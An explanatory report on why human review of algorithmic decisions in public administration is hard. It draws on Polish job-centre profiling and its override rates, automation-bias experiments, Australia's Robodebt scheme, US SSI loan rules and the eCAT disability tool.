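# Why human review of algorithmic decisions is hard in public administration: gathering information, finding time and the cost of overruling a system

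## What an official must do to review an algorithm's output

Public bodies in many countries use software to help decide individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, which family a child-protection worker visits, or which visa application needs a closer look. Often an official, who may be a public employee or a contracted assessor, reviews the software's output and decides whether to act on it.

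The *output* is the score, flag, classification or recommended decision that the system gives the official about one person. *Human review* is the official's check of that output, before or after it takes effect. An official *overrules* (or overrides) an output by deciding the case differently, and the *override rate* is the share of outputs that officials overrule. A *binding output* is one the official has no power to change.

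Reviews range from a glance at the screen before confirming the output to an *independent individual assessment*, in which the official judges one person's case from the facts without taking the output as given. Data protection law calls a decision without meaningful human involvement a *solely automated decision*, and a cursory review can come close to one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

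### Four kinds of output

What an official can check depends on how the software produced its output. The simplest systems, such as the one for Dutch child benefit, apply fixed rules that programmers wrote from the statute. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in 2014 the computer decided 77% of child benefit applications. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a fraud risk or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the facts. When a fixed rule gives a wrong result, someone can in principle find the cause, such as a badly coded rule or a wrong entry. In practice this may be impossible. According to the same paper, the rules in the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems had grown over so many years that even IT experts could not isolate them.

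A statistical score is based on past cases. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems whose rules people write from systems whose rules emerge from data, and gives the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania as an example of the latter. The tool rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 using a logistic regression, a formula that weights each recorded fact and turns the total into a probability. Auditors can read the weights, but an official reviewing a score of 17 cannot tell from it whether this particular family is safe, because the score reflects how families with similar records fared. Even if the official finds that the family is safe, one such case does not show that the formula is wrong.

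Data matching flags cases where two records disagree, but it does not show why they disagree. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared income data from the tax office with the income that welfare recipients had reported to the social security agency. According to the EDPS, discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human checks.

Other systems recommend an action. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe employment-service software that predicts a job seeker's chance of finding work from facts such as age, gender and care duties, then uses that prediction to recommend whether to pay for a training course. The official makes the final choice. The recommendation combines a forecast about the person with a policy about whom to help. An official who thinks the forecast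 is too pessimistic still has to know whether the agency wants to get as many people as possible into jobs or to raise the qualifications of particular groups.

### From the counter to the screen

Political scientists have long studied officials in this position. According to Chang and Brewer (2022), the American scholar Michael Lipsky began arguing in the late 1960s that frontline staff are political actors in their own right. In his 1980 book, he described *street-level bureaucrats*, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. They never have enough time for their cases, so they invent routines, and in Lipsky's view those routines become the policy that citizens actually experience.

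Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed such work in the Dutch student grants office. Officials there used to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

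The office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store data and print decisions. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis named this stage *screen-level bureaucracy*, in which officials still handle cases but have little discretion because they must use fixed templates and digital decision trees. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, there are no longer case handlers, and the people who design the software hold the discretion.

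The change also did some good, since it ended the telephone calls and the rule about sewing. *Digital discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018), a review of the research, suggests a similar trade-off, in which moving discretion into technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) compared 21 case studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that discretion shrank most in employment services, while welfare offices kept more human involvement and the police kept most of their freedom of judgment. The finding about the police rests on a single study, so it deserves less weight than the one about welfare, which draws on 13.

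Software also chooses which cases an official sees. Zouridis and colleagues write that in the Dutch income tax system, the computer decides about 90% of 11 million returns a year and uses fraud-risk rules to set the rest aside. The official therefore first sees a taxpayer's case after the software has flagged it as suspicious. To assess the case independently and individually, the official has to do part of the old street-level job, making telephone calls and weighing circumstances, although the agency has organized the work around the new job.

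### Why governments keep a person in the process

EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, so human review is sometimes required. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator published guidance on what counts as meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the assessor must consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs.

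Governments also expect the official to catch errors, on the grounds that people can learn things the software never receives. In the model used by Tschiatschek and colleagues, the algorithm works from a person's recorded features, while the official can also draw on everything else about the person. They point out that this also allows prejudice about race or gender to influence the official's decision. The EDPS cites an older objection from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, that an organisation installs a system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job properly.

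Bainbridge's objection is weaker for unusual cases, where the official's advantage is easiest to see. The EDPS gives the example of welfare cases in which income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or in which no document shows the claimant's hardship. It recommends that the system refer such cases to a person. But the system must first detect that a case is unusual, and the EDPS warns that many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits.

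The remaining reason is accountability, since someone must answer for a public decision and a named official can. But blame for a system's failure may instead fall on a person who had little control over it. Rystrøm and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a phrase they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. If an official lacked the means to review an output, citizens can blame that official but can't usefully hold them to account.

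### Five steps, and one flag

To make an independent individual assessment, an official must doubt the output, gather facts about the person, analyse those facts under the rules, decide, and then record the decision and defend it if anyone challenges it. These five steps require different amounts of information, time, authority and protection from reprisal. The EDPS uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues (2024), who require a technical means to intervene, access to relevant information, real power to override, and intentions that fit the role. That list does not include time, which the EDPS treats separately as something employers must provide.

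The official must complete five steps in sequence, and a wrong output stands if any one of them fails. If, for illustration, officials complete each step nine times in ten and the steps are independent, they would complete all five in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. About four in ten wrong outputs would therefore stand, even though the staff are good at every step.

The system's design determines whether an official must act for an output to take effect. Putri and Syahrina use a scale by Boos (2024) on which a "suggesting" system's output takes effect only if the official approves it, while an "offloading" system's output takes effect unless the official intervenes. A hurried official can let an error through by clicking to approve a suggestion or, if the system is offloading, by doing nothing.

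A hypothetical case shows what the steps involve. A disabled man in the United States lives on Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for people with very little money. In March his aunt lends him $1,200 to repair his car, and he does not report it. A program that compares bank deposits with declared income flags the $1,200 as undeclared income and marks his March SSI payment for recovery. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for the SSA-2854 & SSA-2855* explains that friends and relatives often lend informally to people on SSI, and the agency has special forms for these loans.

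A benefit officer opens the file. The flag is accurate but incomplete, since the man did receive money that he did not declare. To doubt the flag, the officer has to know that the program compares deposits with declarations and has no data on why anyone sent the money, and she needs time to think about that. Two habits can also make her less likely to question it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other information contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. Reading mammograms in an experiment is very different from reviewing benefits, but the result suggests that expertise alone does not prevent automation bias. *Selective adherence* is the habit of following an output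 mainly when it agrees with what the official already believed. An officer who thinks that people on SSI hide money will see no reason to look further.

Suppose the officer does look further. A gift and a loan look the same in bank records, so she has to gather facts from people. *SI 01120.220 Cash Loans* (2024), part of the Social Security Administration's staff manual, requires her to obtain statements from both borrower and lender if there is no written agreement that covers the requirements. The statements must be either signed or recorded in a report of the contact. She uses the borrower's form in a personal interview, sends the lender's form with a cover letter, and waits for the aunt to answer. She must also find out whether any of the $1,200 was still in the account in April, because money from a genuine loan is not income but does count towards the man's resources if he keeps it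 into the next month.

Then she analyses what she has. Under the manual an informal loan is genuine only if it passes five tests:

- state law would enforce the agreement;
- the agreement was already in force when the money changed hands;
- both sides acknowledge a duty to repay;
- there is a plan for repayment;
- the plan is feasible, given the size of the loan and the borrower's income, resources and living costs.

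The outcome can depend on how the aunt describes the arrangement. There is a duty to repay if she says that her nephew must pay back $50 a month from June, but a statement that he need only repay her when he can afford it does not create one on its own. The manual gives a similar example in which an applicant calls $200 a month from an adult child a loan, the child says that repayment would be welcome but is not required, and the officer finds that there is no loan. If the aunt gave a similar answer, the flag on her nephew's file would be right and a proper review would confirm it. Feasibility is harder to judge, because two careful officers could disagree about whether a man on SSI can spare $50 a month. The officer needs to know the rule and her state's law on oral agreements. If she cannot settle the question, she can refer it to regional staff, which takes more time.

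Suppose the officer accepts the loan as a valid explanation for the flag. She then needs formal authority to act on that conclusion and software that lets her do so. If the program has no way to enter "loan", or if only a supervisor can close a flag without recovering money, her conclusion does not change the outcome for the man.

Finally, the manual requires the officer to document the man's claim about the loan and her own finding. In this invented office, she could have accepted the flag with one click. Overruling it means producing a longer file and putting her name to a judgment that others can attack. The EDPS observes that people may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. An officer therefore needs some protection at this step, and the Social Security Administration provides it on one point. If the nephew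 never repays his aunt, the finding that the loan was genuine still stands, and staff are not to reopen the question unless he gave incorrect information.

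## How often officials overrule the system, and what the rate shows

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Client counsellors, the officials who ran it, could change the result but almost never did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, put the override rate at 0.58%. They cite a letter that the labour ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015, and they do not give the number of cases the rate is based on.

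The group, which the ministry called a profile, determined what help a person could apply for. Profile I was for people likely to find a job soon and mostly offered job placement. Profile II offered the widest choice of training, subsidised work and other programmes. Profile III covered about a third of the unemployed and made them ineligible for nearly everything the job centres regularly provided. The special programmes meant to replace that help hardly existed in many places, and the rules included no way to appeal against a profile.

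A counsellor who disagreed with the program could pick another profile. She then had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) cites ministry data showing that counsellors accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first half-year. That matches the 0.58% and suggests that both figures describe the same early months. Just over half of the counsellors (51.7%) had made no corrections, and in 32% of job centres nobody had made any. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give 49.3% as the share of counsellors who had made at least one. The two shares add up to 101%, so either one is slightly off or they refer to different dates. AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* gives a rougher figure of just under 1 in 100, also from early statistics.

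Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues write that the system worked almost like automated decision-making in its first months, and they think corrections probably became more common in later years. But a ministry official could have taken the same 0.58% correction rate as proof that the profiles were good. Choosing between these interpretations requires some arithmetic.

### What the rate can reveal

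Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that officials overrule, and *f* the share of right outputs that they overrule by mistake. Out of all outputs, *e·d* are errors that an official catches and (1 − *e*)·*f* are right outputs that an official spoils. The override rate *R* is the sum of the two:

*R* = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The software logs only *R*. But the second term cannot be negative, so *e·d* is at most *R*, and *d* is at most *R*/*e*.

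Polish counsellors changed 58 of every 10,000 profiles. If 10% of profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 58 of 1,000 errors, or 5.8%, and left at least 942 uncorrected. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have corrected all 50 errors and still made eight mistaken changes.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors per 10,000 outputs | Largest share that 58 overrides could catch | Fewest errors left standing |
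|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 58% | 42 |
| 5% | 500 | 11.6% | 442 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5.8% | 942 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2.9% | 1,942 |

The figures in the third column are upper limits, and the true share could be zero in every row. There is some reason to think the Polish share was well below its limit. The ministry's training manual let counsellors change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers. Counsellors may therefore have made some of the 58 changes because they were suspicious of the unemployed person, even though the output had no flaw.

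High rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose that officials overrule 30% of outputs. They may be alert and the system poor. But if only 5% of the outputs are wrong, then at least 25 of every 30 overrides are mistakes, and the officials are overturning more than a quarter of the right outputs. A rising rate could mean that officials have become more careful or that the system has become worse. If an agency set a target for overrides, its staff could meet it entirely by overruling correct outputs.

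To correct an error, an official also has to notice it and then act on it. If she notices a share *n* of the wrong outputs and acts on a share *a* of those, the share of errors she corrects is *d* = *n·a*. With 10% of profiles wrong, the Polish ceiling of 5.8% is equally consistent with counsellors noticing 58% of the errors and correcting a tenth of those, or noticing only 5.8% and correcting them all. Better information would help officials who miss errors but do little for those who notice them and don't act on them.

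Officials may rarely overrule a system because it is usually right, because they do not notice when it is wrong, or because they notice but leave the output unchanged. All three reasons can apply in the same office.

### Were the Polish profiles right?

Nobody seems to have measured the share of wrong profiles, but findings by researchers and auditors make a figure as low as 0.5% hard to believe. The program used answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and time out of work, came from the job centre's records, and the counsellor chose the rest from fixed lists during an interview. One question, about what made it difficult for a person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. These did not include homelessness or a criminal record, though counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that both came up repeatedly.

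Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined how the ministry had built the formula, using documents that the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had won in court and others leaked to the press. They concluded that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a model from psychological testing. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged the system ineffective and capable of discrimination, according to AlgorithmWatch. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

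None of this yields a value for *e*. A deeper difficulty is that a "wrong profile" had no agreed meaning. Parliament's statute named the three profiles and listed the help that went with each, but did not define who belonged in which. Only the algorithm did that, and the ministry kept it secret until an administrative court ruled against the ministry in 2016. The benefit officer in the earlier example of the aunt's loan had five written tests to apply. A Polish counsellor who doubted that a man with a bad back belonged in profile III had only her own impression of him to go on, so she could hardly be expected to detect errors reliably.

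An agency could estimate its error rate by having experienced officials decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the output. Where the law sets criteria, the disagreements would give a rough estimate of *e*, although some would be due to the officials' own mistakes. An estimate based on appeals is easier to get but biased, because people who appeal are not typical. Poland did not allow appeals against a profile, so it could not make this estimate either.

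### People who can see the contrary evidence

Many writers on human review worry that officials trust computers too much, but most of the evidence comes from aviation and healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested the idea on a public-sector task in three survey experiments in the Netherlands.

Each participant acted as a school board member. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so the participant had to choose one to let go. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher, which was positive for one, mixed for another and negative for the third. It also showed a score from 1 to 10 that predicted each teacher's performance. The researchers told half of the participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants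 had. They told everyone that the score was 95% accurate.

The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the researchers never gave the 4 to the teacher with the negative evaluation. A participant who followed the score therefore had to dismiss the teacher with the 4, against what the personnel officer had written.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from consultants |
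|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the three groups. The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. With the two groups of citizens combined, the researchers estimated that they could detect a gap of about five percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller bias.

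The civil servants were surveyed in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal involving childcare benefits. The tax authorities had used an algorithm to flag benefit applications for closer checks, with nationality as one of its criteria, and employees reviewed the flagged applications by hand. The data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so this was a real case in which human review had failed to remove a system's bias. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a gap that could be due to chance. The wariness may well have come from the news, in which case it could fade.

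Around nine in ten participants overruled the score, while Polish counsellors overruled six profiles in a thousand. The study's design explains part of the gap. The researchers showed people only cases in which the score conflicted with other evidence, put that evidence in the next column in plain words, and asked for no written justification. In the formula's terms, participants were almost certain to notice the conflict and needed no extra effort to act on it.

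The experiments therefore count against one popular explanation of low override rates, that people defer to a computer whatever else they know. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's definition of automation bias also covers failing to search properly for other information, and participants in these experiments had nothing to search for. An official who sees only a profile and a blank space for comments has to look elsewhere for contrary evidence, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment had to find it in the image itself.

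The experiments also cannot show whether overruling the score was right, because the teachers were invented and there was no correct answer. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy could reasonably follow the score of 4.

### Following the output when it fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also be more willing to follow the system's output for some groups of people than for others. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% of those who saw the Moroccan name followed the score and dismissed her, compared with 8.6% of those who saw a Dutch name.

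The researchers treat this as evidence of selective adherence, but it is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test they had registered in advance (p = 0.04) but not on a two-sided one (p = 0.08). It also came mostly from people who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share who followed the score was 6.2% for the Dutch name and 12.9% for the Moroccan one. When the score came from an algorithm, the shares were 10.6% and 11.6%. The researchers had expected an algorithm to make the bias worse, because people might feel freer to act on their prejudices when a supposedly neutral number supported them, but they found no sign of this. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that algorithms reduce the bias either.

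The civil servants did the opposite, following a low score less often for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0% of cases) than for the Dutch one (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to greater awareness of discrimination after the scandal. That is plausible, but they had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. People may also hide prejudice in a survey more easily than in their daily work.

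Evidence from American courts is stronger on this point because some of it concerns real defendants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which in 2011 made judges consult a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Judges released more people at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to overrule a similar score for a Black one. Similarly, in experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public relied more on an algorithm when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one.

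An overall override rate can hide this pattern. Suppose officials overrule 2% of unfavourable outputs for one ethnic group and 10% for another of the same size. The agency would report a rate of 6%, which looks like healthy scepticism. But if the outputs were equally accurate for both groups, people in the first would get far less protection from errors.

### Scores that officials pass over

Polish counsellors received a recommended decision, so the software could count how often they rejected it. Many child-protection agencies instead give officials a score, such as 11 out of 20. Unless the agency decides which scores should lead to an investigation, officials have no recommendation to overrule and the agency has no override rate to report.

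Researchers have had to find other ways to study how officials use such scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This is a sensible way to use a score that separates families poorly in the middle of the range. It also means that an error in a mid-range score does little damage, but caseworkers are likely to take a score seriously when an error has pushed a family to the top of the scale.

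A randomized evaluation in Northampton County, in the United States, had broadly similar results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months and compared outcomes when supervisors received a risk score alongside the case records with outcomes when they received no score. With the score, more children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. The researchers also found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. This is some reassurance about selective adherence, although officials could treat individual families unevenly without changing the overall gap.

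A design of this kind can separate a system's influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway, which a count of overrides cannot do. Suppose that officials would reach the same decision as a system in 95% of cases without seeing its output, and in 99% of cases when they do see it. The output has then changed the result in only about 4% of cases, even though the override rate of 1% looks like nearly total deference. In Poland, counsellors accepted 99.4% of profiles, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of those profiles they would have chosen by themselves.

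Sometimes officials do not look at the output. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with 4,681 reported families, teams deciding which families to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20. They did so in at least 73% of decisions, so they may have decided without the tool in up to 27%. Decisions made without the tool would not be logged as overrides, even though those teams set the system aside more completely than someone who reads a score and rejects it.

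Officials also differ in how closely their decisions match the system's output. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined how workers at a child abuse hotline decided which reports to pass on for investigation. Less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the tool's score than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The senior workers were also far more likely to send a report for investigation, even after the researchers accounted for the score and other features of the case.

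Experienced staff may notice errors that newcomers miss. But senior workers who send more families for investigation whatever the score may also be keeping an old habit, and how closely each group followed the score does not show which was right. The finding does suggest that an agency's override rate could fall over the years with no change in the software, as people who learned the job without it retire. Child welfare hotlines have high staff turnover, so this could happen quickly.

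### Noticing an error and leaving it

In 2019, as Poland was about to abolish profiling, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one official who did profiling in each of a representative sample of 190 job centres. They asked what these officials did when an automatic result seemed wrong. 18% said they always corrected it, 40% mostly did, 9% did about half the time, 24% mostly did not, and 9% never did. So a third of the officials usually or always left in place a profile they thought was wrong.

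This is direct evidence that some officials have doubts and do not act on them, but it is less clear how much of the 0.58% correction rate this explains. If "mostly" means three times in four and "mostly not" means one time in four, the officials in the 2019 survey would have corrected about 59% of the profiles they doubted. If counsellors corrected doubted profiles at the same rate in the first half-year, they doubted only about one profile in a hundred. If they doubted one in ten, they corrected only about 6% of those.

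Going by these rough numbers, most errors went uncorrected because counsellors never questioned the profile. But people tend to overstate their conscientiousness in surveys, and staff in 2019 had had five years to get used to the program. Counsellors may well have kept more of their doubts to themselves in the early months.

The accounts of why they did so agree on the main points. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska blame the written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Neither account gives the number of counsellors who had each reason. A hurried official is also less likely to notice an error and less willing to write a paragraph about it.

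Local practice seems to have mattered a lot, because chance can't explain why 32% of offices made no corrections. If every profile had the same 0.58% chance of correction, an office would have about a 31% chance of making none in 200 profiles, but only about a 0.3% chance in 1,000. Most job centres must have gone far beyond 200, since at the start they had to profile everyone on their registers as well as new arrivals. In some of the offices that made no corrections, managers presumably discouraged changes or counsellors assumed that the program decided. AlgorithmWatch describes such a split, with the computer as the ultimate decision-maker in many areas and only one part of a wider assessment in others.

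*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same Polish tool, criticises earlier research for concentrating on officials' cognitive limits. It identifies four other influences on how frontline staff supervise a system: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology itself. The differences between offices fit that view better than an explanation based on human psychology, which should not vary so much from one Polish town to the next.

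Counsellors could also disagree with the program without leaving a trace. They chose most of the answers from which it calculated the profile, and the unemployed person could not see what they ticked. When a homeless man explained why he could not find work, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought his lack of an address put employers off. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. AlgorithmWatch mentions staff who adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A counsellor who did this by choosing answers that produced the profile she had in mind had in effect overruled the program, but the ministry's statistics would have counted her as agreeing with it.

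## Finding information the system does not hold

An official who doubts an output usually starts with the case file. The file often contains the same data the software used, so a mistake in the data appears in both the output and the file.

Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people and 100 of the flags are wrong. In 20 of these cases the program miscalculated. In the other 80 it calculated correctly from a wrong or incomplete record. Even an official who correctly repeats every calculation from the file will catch only the 20 miscalculations, a fifth of the errors, and will confirm the other 80 wrong flags.

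To check a decision independently, a reviewer needs information from a separate source, and a second database does not always provide it. If an employer reports the wrong wage to the tax office, which passes it to the benefits agency, the two bodies' records agree only because both come from the employer's report. German administrative law requires an authority to search more widely and consider relevant facts that its automated procedure would miss.

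### A correct total and a false debt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an official could have verified every figure and still reached the wrong result. A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered a longer period, often a whole year. When the program had no more detailed earnings data, it spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

In an invented example, a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year, correctly declaring no income. The tax office has a record of her total earnings for the year, $20,800, which average $800 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Based on this average, she appears to have hidden $800 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or $10,400 in total. The debt calculated from this would be less than $10,400, because each dollar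 of earnings reduces a benefit by less than a dollar, but she actually owes nothing.

An official could confirm the total with the tax office, read the woman's declarations and redo the division without finding a mistake. Those records don't show when she earned the money, but her payslips would.

Before Robodebt, compliance staff often got such details from employers, using a legal power to demand them. Under the scheme, the department wrote to the recipient and asked her to confirm or correct her income, sometimes from jobs that had ended years earlier. If she did not respond or could not find the payslips, the department could use the averaged figure to claim a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

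An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists. Under Robodebt, a missing payslip counted against the recipient, even though people who declared their income honestly also lose payslips.

It can still be reasonable to ask citizens for evidence that they can provide more easily than the agency can. The man on SSI in the earlier example knows why his aunt sent him $1,200 and can easily explain it. But the department could often get old payroll records from employers more easily than a citizen could, because it had the power to demand them and its staff had experience in doing so. A former waitress might have to trace the owner of a café that had closed. The department saved staff time by leaving the search to people like her.

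### Where else an official can look

The claimant is usually the easiest source to reach. The official seldom needs a special power to get answers, because a claimant who ignores reasonable questions risks losing the claim. A telephone call may settle the matter in a day, while a letter can take weeks. But people move house, misunderstand the question or forget what happened. They also have an interest in the answer, which is why the Social Security Administration asks the lender as well as the borrower about an informal loan.

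Employers can say when someone worked and what she earned on each payday. An agency needs a statutory power to make them answer, and it may wait weeks for a reply. Businesses close or throw away old records, and an employer who paid cash without declaring it has a reason to lie. The request may also reveal to an employer that someone has claimed benefits, which she may have wanted to keep private.

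Banks owe their customers confidentiality, so an agency that wants to see account records needs the customer's consent or a law that overrides that duty. A written request is slow, but an automated link can return results for millions of accounts. May (2026) reports in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* that the country's social development department and social security agency have contracted commercial banks to verify applicants' income. A bank can report how much money arrived and often who sent it, but it may not know whether the money was a wage, a loan or a payment meant for somebody else.

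Doctors generally need the patient's permission to release records. Under US disability regulations, an examiner who has asked for records and received nothing sends a reminder 10 to 20 days later, then allows at least 10 more days, so she can wait three weeks or more and still have no records. The agency can also arrange and pay for an examination, but the claimant may miss the appointment.

The Social Security Administration's *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026) allows a disability examiner to write the explanation without a medical consultant if staff cannot obtain any medical evidence despite every reasonable effort and the claimant misses the examination without a good reason. But an empty medical file is hard to interpret, because the claimant may be healthy, unable to afford a doctor, or too ill to keep appointments.

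Other agencies can share data if a law or formal agreement allows it. Once the systems are linked, an official may receive a record within seconds, but the record may be years out of date. An official who spots an error in another agency's register usually has no power to correct it, and the error will return at the next data match unless that agency fixes it.

A home visit can reveal things that no register contains, such as whether a disabled man can climb the stairs to his flat, but it is the slowest and most intrusive option. The official usually needs the person's consent, though someone who refuses may lose their benefits. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed New York to end aid to a mother who had refused a caseworker's home visit. The official also sees only one day of someone's life and may misjudge it, as the head of the Dutch student grants office did when a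 student arrived by car.

An official rarely needs all of these sources, but she does need to work out which one could settle her doubt.

### When a fact has no place on the screen

An official who finds a relevant fact must also be able to use it. The Polish counsellors, for example, had no answer to tick for homelessness.

Software can also shape the order in which an official reasons. The US Social Security Administration built the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) to guide examiners through disability claims and to produce a written explanation of each decision. It did not score claimants or recommend a result, but it structured how examiners reached and recorded theirs. For adults, it followed five steps, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) describes:

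1. If the claimant is doing substantial paid work, the agency refuses the claim.
2. If the claimant has no severe impairment, the agency refuses the claim.
3. If the impairment meets or equals one on an official list and will last long enough, the agency accepts the claim.
4. If the claimant can still do a previous job, the agency refuses the claim.
5. If the claimant can do other work, given age, education and experience, the agency refuses the claim. Otherwise it accepts it.

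The examiner stops at the first step that settles the claim. Her entries also determined which questions eCAT presented next. If she entered that the claimant was working, for example, she got a series of questions about the work. An early mistake could therefore lead her away from the questions that would have exposed it. Some users asked for an alert when an examiner recorded a claimant as working in one section and not working in another, which suggests that eCAT accepted such contradictions at the time.

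Examiners could write free text in eCAT. In archived instructions, the Social Security Administration told them to explain their assessment of a claimant's transferable skills in a text box. But this text probably did little to change which questions came next, because the structured entries determined them. An examiner could record an unusual fact in the text box and find that no later question took account of it.

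The inspector general found that only one of four offices at one state agency had received training from the eCAT team. In the other three, most examiners decided the claim first and then filled in eCAT to match. The inspector general regarded this as a misuse of the tool, partly because the written explanation did not always include all of the examiner's reasoning. But because these examiners formed their own judgment before using the software, they may have assessed claims more independently than their colleagues while leaving a worse record of how they decided.

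There was a good case for the guided steps. Users told the inspector general that eCAT made it difficult to miss a step and helped new staff, which mattered because trainees made up 17.6% of examiners in the state agencies in September 2010. Staff who handled later stages of claims found the explanations easier to follow. It is less clear whether decisions improved, since a 2008 study at one state agency found no significant change in quality.

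According to Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the Social Security Administration later used version 9.0 of eCAT to stop examiners from using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination. This is one of the rules for the fifth step, on whether a claimant can do other work. Without changing the regulation, the agency made the change through the software's configuration.

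Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, argues in this opinion article that such changes are hard to challenge. Judges review a claim using the explanation eCAT produced. If the software has ruled out an argument, that argument is missing from the explanation, and a judge cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or was unable to use it.

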